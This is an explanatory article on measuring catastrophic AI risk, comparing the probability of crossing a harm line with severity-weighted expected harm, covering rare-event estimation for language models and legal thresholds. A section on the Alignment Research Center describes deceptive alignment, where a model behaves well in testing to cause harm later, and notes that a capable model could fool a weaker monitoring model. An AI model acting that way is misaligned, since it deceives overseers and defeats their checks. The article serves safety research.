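# Measuring catastrophic AI risk: the probability of crossing a catastrophe line versus expected harm weighted by severity

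## What do the two measures of catastrophic risk count?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that an AI system will cause, or help someone to cause, harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or billions of dollars of damage. Regulators have begun to ask for estimates of this risk. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 state law, both push developers of advanced models to assess it but leave most of the method undefined. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on the state of the art.

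Before collecting data to estimate catastrophic risk, researchers have to choose between two main measures. The binary measure is the probability that an outcome is at least as bad as some fixed catastrophe line. The severity-weighted measure, or expected harm, multiplies the harm from each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, so a harm twice as large counts twice as much. The two measures can rank the same pair of AI systems in opposite orders.

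"Risk" can mean either measure, so ordinary usage doesn't settle the choice between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the word's meanings both the probability of an unwanted event, which is the oldest of the quantitative senses, and the statistical expectation value of that event. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that *ISO/IEC Guide 51*, the root of many product-safety standards, defines risk as a "combination" of the probability and the severity of harm. That definition allows multiplying the two, but it also allows other ways of combining them.

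### From outputs to severity

For both measures, a model receives inputs from some distribution, which specifies how often each kind of input occurs. The model produces an output, which may lead to harm. The severity of that harm, S, might be a number of deaths, a sum in dollars, or one of a few ordered levels, as in nuclear and aviation safety engineering. S is never negative, and it is zero for the great majority of outputs. It is a random variable because its value depends on which input arrives, which output the model happens to generate, and what people then do with that output.

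*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) addresses a version of this problem without the severity scale. Given a model and a formally specified input distribution, the problem is to estimate the probability that the output has some yes-or-no property when that probability is too small for random sampling to reveal. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) gives each response a real-valued severity score and estimates the probability that the score reaches a threshold. In one of its tests, the score was the length of the response and the threshold was 20,000 tokens (word fragments), because runaway responses waste computing resources.

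Eshra and colleagues' results show that the estimated probability depends heavily on the inputs. They used a random procedure to assemble prompts from the tokens in a language model's vocabulary. For Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B, the estimated probability of a runaway response was 0.545 when the prompts came from Nemotron's own vocabulary and 0.0093 when they came from that of a small Qwen model. They conclude that the probability describes a model together with a prompt distribution, and they warn against reading their figures as rates in real use. Expected harm also describes the two together, because it averages over the same inputs.

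S varies even when the input is fixed, because language models usually pick each token partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When 10,000 answers were sampled for each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

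Both experiments score text, so neither measures the last source of chance, which is what happens after the output leaves the model. A harmful answer that nobody acts on can get the same score as one that leads to a death. The scores therefore measure S only to the extent that they reflect consequences.

### The two definitions

Let c be the catastrophe line, the severity at or above which an outcome counts as catastrophic. The binary measure is

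P(S ≥ c).

The severity-weighted measure is the expected value of S. If the possible severities are s₁, s₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

E[S] = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …

The binary measure, P(S ≥ c), is also an average. It is the expected value of a function that equals 1 when S ≥ c and 0 otherwise. Angell and colleagues use this identity in their estimator. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 1, and they count a score of 0.75 or more as 1 and anything lower as 0. A catastrophe detector likewise assigns 1 to catastrophic outputs, the sort of tail event discussed in the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, and 0 to all others. So the two measures differ only in what each outcome contributes to the average. With the line at $1 billion, a loss of $2 billion and a loss of $2 trillion each contribute 1 to the binary measure, and a loss of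 $999 million contributes nothing. In expected harm, each loss contributes its own size.

If a model produces n outputs a year and each crosses the line with probability p, the expected number of crossings is np. The probability of at least one crossing is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ if the outputs are independent. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The expected number of harmful outputs is one a day, but only about 63% of days would contain any, because some days would contain more than one. For rare catastrophes, the expected number and the probability are nearly equal. If the expected number is 0.01 a year, the probability of at least one is 0.00995.

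*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats expected harm, the severity-weighted measure, as the basic quantity for the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and biological weapons. For each route by which an attacker might cause harm, the paper multiplies the expected attempts per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the expected harm per success. It then adds up the routes and subtracts the harm attackers would have caused without AI, which gives the harm attributable to AI. Because expected harm per success is an average, it can be the same for a route whose successes always cost $10 million and a route whose successes usually cost nothing but occasionally cost $10 billion.

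### Kaplan and Garrick's set of triplets

The standard reference for what a risk estimate should contain is Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They held that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario forms a triplet with its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets.

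To plot the set of scenarios, Kaplan and Garrick listed them in order of damage and added up their probabilities, starting with the worst. The running total at each scenario is the probability of damage at least that great. Plotted against damage, these totals form a series of descending steps. Kaplan and Garrick called a smooth line through the steps the risk curve, though "exceedance curve" is more descriptive.

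They objected to the slogan that risk is probability times consequence, and preferred to say that it is probability *and* consequence, because multiplication equates a likely small harm with an unlikely large one. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a page from an engineering textbook, describes two such accidents: one that kills 10 people, with a yearly probability of 1 in 100, and one that kills 100, with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000. Each contributes 0.1 expected deaths a year, but a hospital planning its emergency capacity would still want to know which one it faced.

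Nobody knows the true frequency of a rare accident, so Kaplan and Garrick proposed a family of curves, each with a stated level of confidence, instead of a single curve. For example, an analyst might be 90% sure that damage of a given size or worse occurs no more often than a particular curve indicates. They also added a residual category, with its own probability, for scenarios that nobody had thought of. That category may matter a lot for AI because, as Jackson and colleagues argue, analysts cannot specify and bound the ways AI can fail as they can for a reactor. Because evidence is thin, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, ask assessors for bands of likelihood and severity, often an order of magnitude wide, instead of exact figures.

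### Height and area

On the exceedance curve, the binary measure is easy to find. Go along the horizontal axis to c and read off the height.

Expected harm is there too, as the area under the curve. For any severity that cannot be negative,

E[S] = ∫ P(S ≥ s) ds, with s running from 0 to infinity.

To see why, suppose that S is a whole number of dollars and think of a loss as a stack of single dollars. A loss of $500 includes a first dollar, a second dollar and so on up to the five-hundredth. The first dollar goes whenever S ≥ 1, the second whenever S ≥ 2, and the k-th whenever S ≥ k. The expected loss is therefore P(S ≥ 1) + P(S ≥ 2) + P(S ≥ 3) and so on, which is the sum of the heights of the curve, one dollar at a time. Finer units turn the sum into the integral. (If S could be negative, because some outputs do good, the formula would need a second term for the benefits.)

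We can check this with the two TU Delft accidents. The probability of at least 10 deaths is 0.011, because either accident would kill at least that many people, and the probability of more than 10 is 0.001. The area is made up of a strip 10 deaths wide and 0.011 high and a strip 90 deaths wide and 0.001 high. That gives 0.11 + 0.09 = 0.2 expected deaths a year, the same as multiplying each accident's deaths by its probability and adding the results.

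Insurers routinely use both quantities. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), an actuarial article, defines the average annual loss as the sum of probability times loss. In its example of five hurricane categories, the losses range from $1 million, with a yearly probability of 0.04, to $15 million, with a yearly probability of 0.003, and the average annual loss is $278,000.

The area under the curve is $278,000 only if no year can have two hurricanes, as the article assumes. But the heights in its table come from a formula for independent storms, and the area under those is about $274,000. That formula describes only the worst storm of the year, so it leaves out the $4,000 of damage from second storms. Actuaries therefore keep separate curves for the largest single loss in a year and the year's total loss.

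### Two invented models

The following figures are invented. Model A and Model B each produce one billion outputs a year, and the harms they cause come in three sizes.

| Harm per outcome | Model A: outcomes per year | Model A: expected harm | Model B: outcomes per year | Model B: expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor, $1,000 | 1,000,000 | $1,000 million | 10,000 | $10 million |
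| Serious, $1 million | 100 | $100 million | 20 | $20 million |
| Catastrophe, $10 billion | 0.0001 | $1 million | 0.01 | $100 million |
| Total | | $1,101 million | | $130 million |

This example uses a catastrophe line of $1 billion, which has a legal precedent. According to Anterola and colleagues' summary, SB 53 covers risks of contributing to more than $1 billion in damage, or to death or serious injury for more than 50 people. Only the bottom row of harms crosses the $1 billion line. Model A has 0.0001 such outcomes a year, or one in 10,000 years of use, and Model B has 0.01, or one in 100 years, so B is 100 times worse on the binary measure.

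Ranking the models by expected harm reverses the order. Model A causes $1.101 billion of harm in an average year and Model B causes $130 million, so A is about 8.5 times worse. Minor harms make up 91% of A's total. Catastrophes account for less than 0.1% of A's total, compared with 77% of B's.

The exceedance curves show why the two measures disagree. Their height here is a yearly frequency rather than a probability, but this doesn't affect the argument. Outcomes of at least $1,000 happen about a million times a year with Model A and about ten thousand times with Model B. For outcomes of at least $1 million, the frequencies are about 100 and 20. The curves cross above $1 million, where A's frequency drops to 0.0001 and B's only to 0.01, and both stay level out to $10 billion. The binary measure compares the heights at $1 billion, where B is higher. Expected harm compares the total areas under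 the curves, and A's is larger because its extra area below the crossing exceeds B's extra area above it.

Kaplan and Garrick drew a curve for each of two designs and remarked that the risks were clearly different, but that neither could readily be called bigger. They wrote that an analyst can always rank the risks by reducing each curve to a single number, but only with a great loss of information. For A and B, the ranking depends on which number the analyst chooses.

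The comparison also depends on applying the line to single outcomes rather than to the year's total. Model A's minor harms come to about $1 billion every year and its serious harms add about $100 million, so if the harms are independent, A's total would pass $1 billion in practically every year. Model B's would do so about one year in a hundred. If the line applied to yearly totals, A would therefore score about 100 times worse than B on the binary measure. Applying it to single outcomes fits SB 53, which, as Anterola and colleagues note, counts the damage from a single incident. Expected harm is the same either way, because the average of a yearly total is the sum of the averages of its parts.

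## Why do most estimates treat catastrophe as a yes-or-no event?

Most published methods for estimating how often a language model will do something disastrous use the binary measure. One reason is that researchers use "catastrophe" to mean an event that should never happen. The other is that, with a limited number of samples, the probability of a yes-or-no event is much easier to estimate than an average that depends on rare, enormous harms.

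### The catastrophe detector

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, sets out the problem with an imaginary AI engineering assistant, M. Given a description x of a project, M suggests an action, M(x). The descriptions come from an input distribution D, and the catastrophe detector C assigns 1 to any action that would lead to large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. The quantity to estimate is

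P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D.

This formula has no scale of severity, and neither does ARC's definition of a catastrophe as a behavior that "must never occur in the real world". By that standard, destroying all life on Earth would be catastrophic, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian would only be undesirable. In effect, the catastrophe line separates harms that people tolerate at some low rate from harms they don't tolerate at any rate.

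If the aim is to reduce the probability of catastrophe to practically zero, severity weights make little difference, because a catastrophe with zero probability adds nothing to expected harm, however severe it would be. The weights start to matter when some probability remains and a developer has to decide how much more to spend on reducing it.

These probabilities can be far too small to show up in testing. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* points out that a released model may run on many more inputs than were used in training, so developers can't rely on training to rule out a behavior that would be unacceptable even once. Testers usually respond with a red team, a group that searches for inputs that make the model misbehave. ARC suggests treating the red team's whole search procedure as the distribution D. The formula then measures the search's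 chance of finding such an input, which may be small but above zero even when the search finds nothing.

ARC worries most about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can cause harm later. Such a model has to judge whether it is being tested, and it will presumably sometimes get this wrong and attempt something catastrophic during a test. A benign model will almost never take a catastrophic action by accident, because such actions are complicated. The deceptive model's probability of catastrophe should therefore be much higher than the benign model's, even if both are tiny.

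This argument holds even if the estimate is inaccurate and the detector is poor. Suppose a deceptive model takes a catastrophic action on one in a billion inputs, a benign model does so on one in a billion billion, and the detector recognizes only 1% of catastrophic actions. Both estimates are then 100 times too low, but the deceptive model's is still a billion times higher. Severity weights would add nothing here, because the aim is to tell the two models apart, not to predict how much damage either would do.

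ARC's default proposal for a crude detector is to have a weaker, trusted model examine each action M suggests, with extra time to think, permission to question M, and instructions to flag anything it doesn't understand. This can still fail if M can identify catastrophic actions that the weaker model can't recognize, because M can then choose those and look benign. It can also fail if the weaker model raises false alarms more often than a deceptive model slips up, which would make real slips hard to distinguish from false alarms.

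ARC admits that it does not know how to build a detector with the properties it needs. It has given this problem low priority because it thinks estimation is more likely to fail. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, Hilton (2025) likewise treats defining the catastrophe as a separate problem that would remain even if estimation were completely solved.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, from November 2025, restates the plan as a contest between two optimization processes. One searches for a distribution D that makes catastrophes as likely as possible, while the other adjusts M to make them as unlikely as possible. The detector still outputs 1 or 0. ARC notes that it could output a probability of catastrophe instead, and uses two values only to simplify the explanation. But a probability still wouldn't measure severity, because an output of 0.5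 would mean a 50% chance that an action was catastrophic, not that it was half as bad as a catastrophe.

The restatement lists two obstacles: a model smarter than its detector could learn to fool it, and random sampling is extremely slow when catastrophes are rare. Most of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) work is on the sampling problem. ARC plans to address the fooling problem with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would check whether an action looks harmless for the usual reasons. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher from June 2026, says that nobody has turned this idea into a precise conjecture and that it is "mostly on the back burner". The plan also needs a graded scale, in the form of a function that gives outputs "goodness scores", but nobody at ARC has built one, and the account describes it as the most neglected part of the agenda.

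### How many samples a yes-or-no event needs

Suppose a detector labels each of n independent outputs 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it is not, and each has probability p of being catastrophic. The variance of a single label is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4 for any model, however severe the catastrophes are. The standard error of the observed fraction of catastrophic outputs is √(p(1 − p)/n), so with 10,000 outputs it is at most 0.005. Estimates of expected harm have no such guarantee, because one outcome missing from the sample can be more harmful than all the sampled outcomes combined.

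But an error of 0.005 is far too large for rare events. The error has to be small relative to p, and this relative error is about 1/√(np). For a relative error of 10%, np must be 100, so the sample must contain about 100 catastrophes. If p is one in a million, that takes about 100 million outputs.

A test that finds no catastrophes, as most do, still puts an upper limit on p. The probability of seeing no events in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were larger than 3/n, the test would have had at least a 95% chance of finding at least one catastrophe. A million outputs with no catastrophe therefore show, with 95% confidence, that p is below about three in a million.

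That can be weak reassurance. Model A and Model B, the invented systems from the previous section, each produce a billion outputs a year. If either produced a million outputs without a catastrophe, its true rate could still be as high as 3,000 catastrophes a year. Model B's actual rate is one catastrophe per 100 billion outputs. Ruling out a higher rate would take 300 billion outputs without a catastrophe, or 300 years of use. Measuring the rate to within 10% would take 10,000 years.

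An estimate of p, the probability that a single use causes a catastrophe, is easy to apply to any number of uses, because the probability of at least one catastrophe in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, that probability is 0.1% for 1,000 uses, 9.5% for 100,000 and 99.995% for 10 million. Expected harm is even easier to scale, since it only needs multiplying by n, but a developer can't tell from it how likely a catastrophe is.

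Safety training makes the sampling problem harder. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that undesirable outputs are often frequent in freshly trained models and that later training makes them rarer. They can then be too rare to observe in testing but still appear once the public is using the model.

### Forecasting from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how a model would behave over tens of thousands of queries by testing it on a few hundred. They give each output a binary label, but use it to define a continuous quantity for each query, the elicitation probability. This is the probability that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behavior. If a model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000, a single trial will almost certainly make the request look safe, but its elicitation probability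 is 0.001.

They use these probabilities to define three quantities that a developer might want to know before release. The table shows these quantities for four invented queries with elicitation probabilities of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.6.

| Quantity | Definition | Value for the four queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among the queries | 0.6 |
| Behavior frequency | The share of queries with an elicitation probability above a threshold, here 0.5 | 25% |
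| Aggregate risk | The probability that at least one query produces the behavior, with one answer per query | 0.604 |

Aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), or 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ when every query has the same elicitation probability p. Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query looks dangerous. If each of 50,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, the worst-query risk is also 0.01%, but the aggregate risk is 99.3%.

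To forecast any of these, Jones and colleagues need to know about queries so unusual that a small test probably won't include them. They turn to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assume that the scores have the tail shape known as Gumbel. In that case, for high scores,

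log P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

which is a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. On the fitted line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here three quarters. The next two exponents are therefore −2.25 and −1.69, which gives a forecast of at least 0.6% for one query in 10,000 and at least 2% for one in 100,000.

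Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the Gumbel method was within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

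The Gumbel method's advantage was larger for behavior frequency, where it was off by a factor of about six or seven on average, compared with thousands for the simpler method. For aggregate risk, with tests of 1,000 queries, the Gumbel method was off by a factor of about 20 on average and the simpler method by about 300. These forecasts are rough, but they give a developer an estimate when a clean test would give only an upper limit.

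The experiments differ somewhat from real use. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests and drew their queries from the same distribution, whereas real attackers change their queries in response to what the model does. To save computation, most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it, so the same instructions in different words would not have counted.

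A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to the real question. Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers and checked whether the keyword appeared anywhere in them. Their forecasts of whether the worst-query risk would exceed 0.5 were right 75% of the time. But this method took much more computation because it required at least 100 answers per query, and 500 for some substances.

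### Sampling from a less safe model

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of answers they need to sample. They draw answers from a second model that is more likely to give harmful ones, then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the second model.

Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 tries and the second model does so once in ten. Of 500 answers from the second model, about 50 will be harmful. If each of those has a weight of 1/1,000, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000, which matches the original model's rate. If the 500 answers had come from the original model, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

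The weights work well only if the second model produces the same kinds of harmful answer as the original. If it rarely produces one of those kinds, most estimates will be too low, but an occasional answer of that kind will have a very large weight and make the estimate too high. Hilton describes this trade-off between making rare events common and keeping them representative.

In Angell and colleagues' tests, importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of one in 10,000. The tests compared the importance-sampling estimates with figures from 10,000 ordinary samples per request, leaving out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. The comparison is therefore a weak check on estimates of probabilities far below one in 10,000.

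The ordinary samples also show how much a test can miss by checking only one answer per request. The table gives the share of harmful requests that drew at least one harmful answer, for Llama-3.1-8B (repeated from earlier) and four other models.

| Model | One answer, always choosing the likeliest token | 10,000 sampled answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
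| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first column but are ten percentage points apart in the second. Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answers to about 82% of the requests. By the 3/n rule, this shows only that its chance of answering each one harmfully is probably below three in 10,000.

Small changes in wording can matter more than the choice of model. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer was 1.4 in 10 million. For the rewording most likely to produce a harmful answer, it was 1.4 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times higher. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the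 risk in deployment. But Angell and colleagues accurately forecast the worst-query risk in 70% of the reworded requests from the other 30%, as Jones and colleagues had done with their own queries.

ARC hopes eventually to do without sampling harmful outputs, because in some cases nobody will be able to find any. *Competing with sampling* describes a detector that outputs 1 only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ outputs, but someone who understood the structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

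So far this approach works only in simple cases. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that for small neural networks with random weights, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error under 30%, using the same amount of computation as N samples. It does not yet work for trained networks. In earlier language-model experiments by Wu and Hilton, which ARC summarizes, importance sampling did better than methods that extrapolate from a model's internal activity. The events had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method was limited to about 65,000 model runs.

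### What the label leaves out

Researchers often have a graded score but reduce it to yes or no, which discards most of its information. Angell and colleagues, for example, used a judge that scores answers to harmful requests as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or higher as harmful. A model whose answers all scored 0.5 would therefore get a harm probability of zero. A model that scored 0.75 once in 1,000 answers and 0 otherwise would get a probability of 0.001, even though the first model's average score would be more than 600 times higher.

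Using a cutoff to label each answer harmful or not gives the result a plain meaning. "One answer in 1,000 is harmful" is easier to interpret than "the average harmfulness is 0.00075", especially when nobody has shown that a score of 1 is twice as bad as a score of 0.5. The cutoff isn't needed to keep the variance down, because scores between 0 and 1 have bounded variance anyway.

Eshra and colleagues make more use of the graded score, but only to reach a binary result. Their simulation uses the score to focus on prompts that draw increasingly severe responses, until the responses reach the threshold. The method needs as few as 200 evaluations and works on models whose internals are hidden, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also estimates the probability of individual rare events without weighting them by severity.

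Ignoring severity above the line matters little if all the outcomes there are about equally bad. If every catastrophe costs between $1 billion and $2 billion, multiplying the expected number of catastrophes by each figure gives lower and upper limits on the expected harm from catastrophes that are only a factor of two apart. If catastrophes cost anywhere from $1 billion to $10 trillion, the limits are a factor of 10,000 apart. The binary measure works well for ARC's example of destroying all life on Earth, because there is no larger version of that event, but much less well for a legal line at $1 billion.

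Severity also matters when developers use an estimate to train a model. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the paper behind ARC's results on random networks, considers a "dangerous" event that is very rare but has a very high loss, the penalty that training tries to minimize. The event might never occur during ordinary training, but a good estimate of its probability could help the model avoid it. The event's contribution to the average loss is its probability multiplied by its loss, so someone still has to decide how large that loss should be.

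The binary measure leaves out all harm below the catastrophe line. Model A's minor and serious harms cost $1.1 billion a year but add nothing to its binary measure. Leaving them out is reasonable if someone else tracks them, as traffic authorities track pedestrian deaths, but not if the binary measure is the only figure anyone reports.

The label also works best when few outcomes lie near the line. Suppose one output in a million is catastrophic and one in 100,000 falls just short. If the detector wrongly flags a tenth of the near misses, it adds another one in a million and doubles the estimate. Models A and B avoid this problem because neither causes any harm between $1 million and $10 billion, so a line at $1 billion falls in a wide gap. Without such a gap, a small change in the line can change the estimate a great deal.

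## How much does the answer change when the catastrophe line moves?

The effect of moving the catastrophe line depends on how steeply the exceedance curve falls between the old line and the new one.

### The size of the effect

Analysts often describe rare, very large losses with a power law. Above some starting severity, the probability of an outcome at least as bad as s is

P(S ≥ s) = C/sᵃ,

where C is a constant and a is the tail index, which determines how fast the probability falls as severity grows. A smaller index means a heavier tail. If the line rises from c to kc, the new probability is

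P(S ≥ kc) = C/(kc)ᵃ = P(S ≥ c)/kᵃ.

Raising the line k-fold therefore divides the probability by kᵃ, wherever the line started.

The catastrophe lines in use are far apart. California's SB 53 sets its line at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about outcomes with more than 1 million deaths, a line 20,000 times higher. The table shows how much that difference would matter, using an invented 1% annual probability of at least 50 deaths.

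| Tail index | Doubling the line divides the probability by | Going from 50 to 1 million deaths divides it by | Yearly probability of at least 1 million deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 141 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 20,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 million | 1 in 283 million |

Three analysts who agreed on the 1% could thus disagree by a factor of 20,000 about the higher line. Small errors in the index also matter more when the line moves further. If the true index is 1.1 and an analyst uses 1, the result is off by 7% when the line doubles and by a factor of 2.7 when it rises 20,000-fold.

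With a thin tail, the same move makes the event practically impossible. If deaths per incident follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10,000, so that P(S ≥ s) = e^(−s/10,000), raising the line from 50 to 1 million deaths divides the probability by about 10⁴³. The effect of doubling the line also depends on where it starts. Raising it from 10,000 to 20,000 deaths divides the probability by 2.7, but raising it from 100,000 to 200,000 divides the probability by about 22,000.

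A real curve can be steep in one place and flat in another. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes losses above a high threshold u with the generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme events. Among losses above u, the probability of exceeding s is

(1 + ξ(s − u)/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β sets the scale of the losses and ξ the heaviness of the tail. Far above u, this behaves like a power law with index 1/ξ. Just above u, the slope is u/β instead, which can be much gentler or much steeper. An index estimated from the most extreme losses may therefore be wrong for a small move near the threshold.

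Perrier also considers an AI system that does no damage until some parameter passes a critical value, and then jumps to a much worse state. If damage jumped from zero to an enormous level, the curve would be flat across the gap, so moving the line within the gap wouldn't change the probability of crossing it. Perrier argues that the probability of enormous damage would then be about the same as the probability of passing the critical value. But in the paper's worked example, damage is small just past the critical value and grows only as the parameter moves further beyond it, so passing the critical value isn't enough to cause enormous damage. The paper has no data and doesn't specify what the parameter would be in a real system.

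### When a different line reverses the ranking

Moving the line can also change which of two systems looks more dangerous. The table shows the number of yearly outcomes at or above each of four lines for the hypothetical Models A and B.

| Catastrophe line | Model A | Model B | Which is worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | 1,000,100 | 10,020 | A, by a factor of 100 |
| $1 million | 100 | 20 | A, by a factor of 5 |
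| $1 billion | 0.0001 | 0.01 | B, by a factor of 100 |
| $100 billion | 0 | 0 | Neither |

A regulator who lowered the line from $1 billion to $1 million would switch from restricting Model B to restricting Model A. With the line at $100 billion, both models would appear to pose no catastrophic risk, because neither causes a loss above $10 billion.

In this example every serious harm costs exactly $1 million, so moving the line from $1 million to $1,000,001 is enough to reverse the ranking. Real losses are more spread out. If two systems have power-law tails, the ranking reverses where their curves cross. Suppose that at some line A has N_A outcomes a year and B has N_B, with tail indices a_A and a_B. The curves cross at that line multiplied by

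(N_A/N_B)^(1/(a_A − a_B)).

Suppose System A has 100 outcomes past the $1 million line and an index of 1.5, while System B has 20 and an index of 1. The curves cross at 5², or 25, times that line, so A is worse below $25 million and B is worse above it. If A's index is 1.1 instead, the multiplier is 5¹⁰ and the curves don't cross until about $10 trillion, which is higher than any line discussed here. So when two curves fall at nearly the same rate, even a badly chosen line can give the right comparison.

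### Lines in law and company policy

SB 53 combines its line for harm to people with the $1 billion line already used for Models A and B. The $1 billion line covers only property damage or loss, according to the law's text, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

New York's RAISE Act now has the same two lines. The governor signed the amending bill on March 27, 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026), and the amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a legal summary).

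Both states originally proposed a higher line for the number of people harmed. It was more than 100 in an earlier draft of SB 53, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and 100 or more in the original RAISE bill on the New York State Senate website. Both states kept the dollar line at $1 billion. Under a power law, halving the line for people multiplies the expected number of crossings by 1.4 if the tail index is 0.5 and by 2.8 if it is 1.5. That change in the line was small compared with the gaps between the lines in these laws and other lines.

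OpenAI uses two lines. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal obligations, uses figures close to California's.

| Where the line appears | People | Money | Dollars per person at the line |
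| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | $20 million |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 killed | $1 billion in property damage or losses | $20 million |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | Roughly $100 million |
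| Saeri and colleagues' expert panel | More than 1 million killed | More than $100 billion in financial loss | $100,000 |

OpenAI says it deliberately set a high line for severe harm so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's line is at least 40 times the legal line in number of people and at least 200 times in dollars. With a tail index of 1, outcomes above OpenAI's line would be rarer than outcomes above the legal line by the same factors.

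But OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities hardly reflect the difference, because both documents describe those capabilities in much the same way. For example, the top cyber tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework* and the "Critical" cyber threshold in the *Preparedness Framework* both describe a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A model can therefore reach the same capability threshold whichever definition of harm applies. The choice of line matters much more when someone has to estimate the probability of crossing it.

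The higher line may also change. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). If the new version defines severe harm differently, estimates made under the two versions will not be directly comparable.

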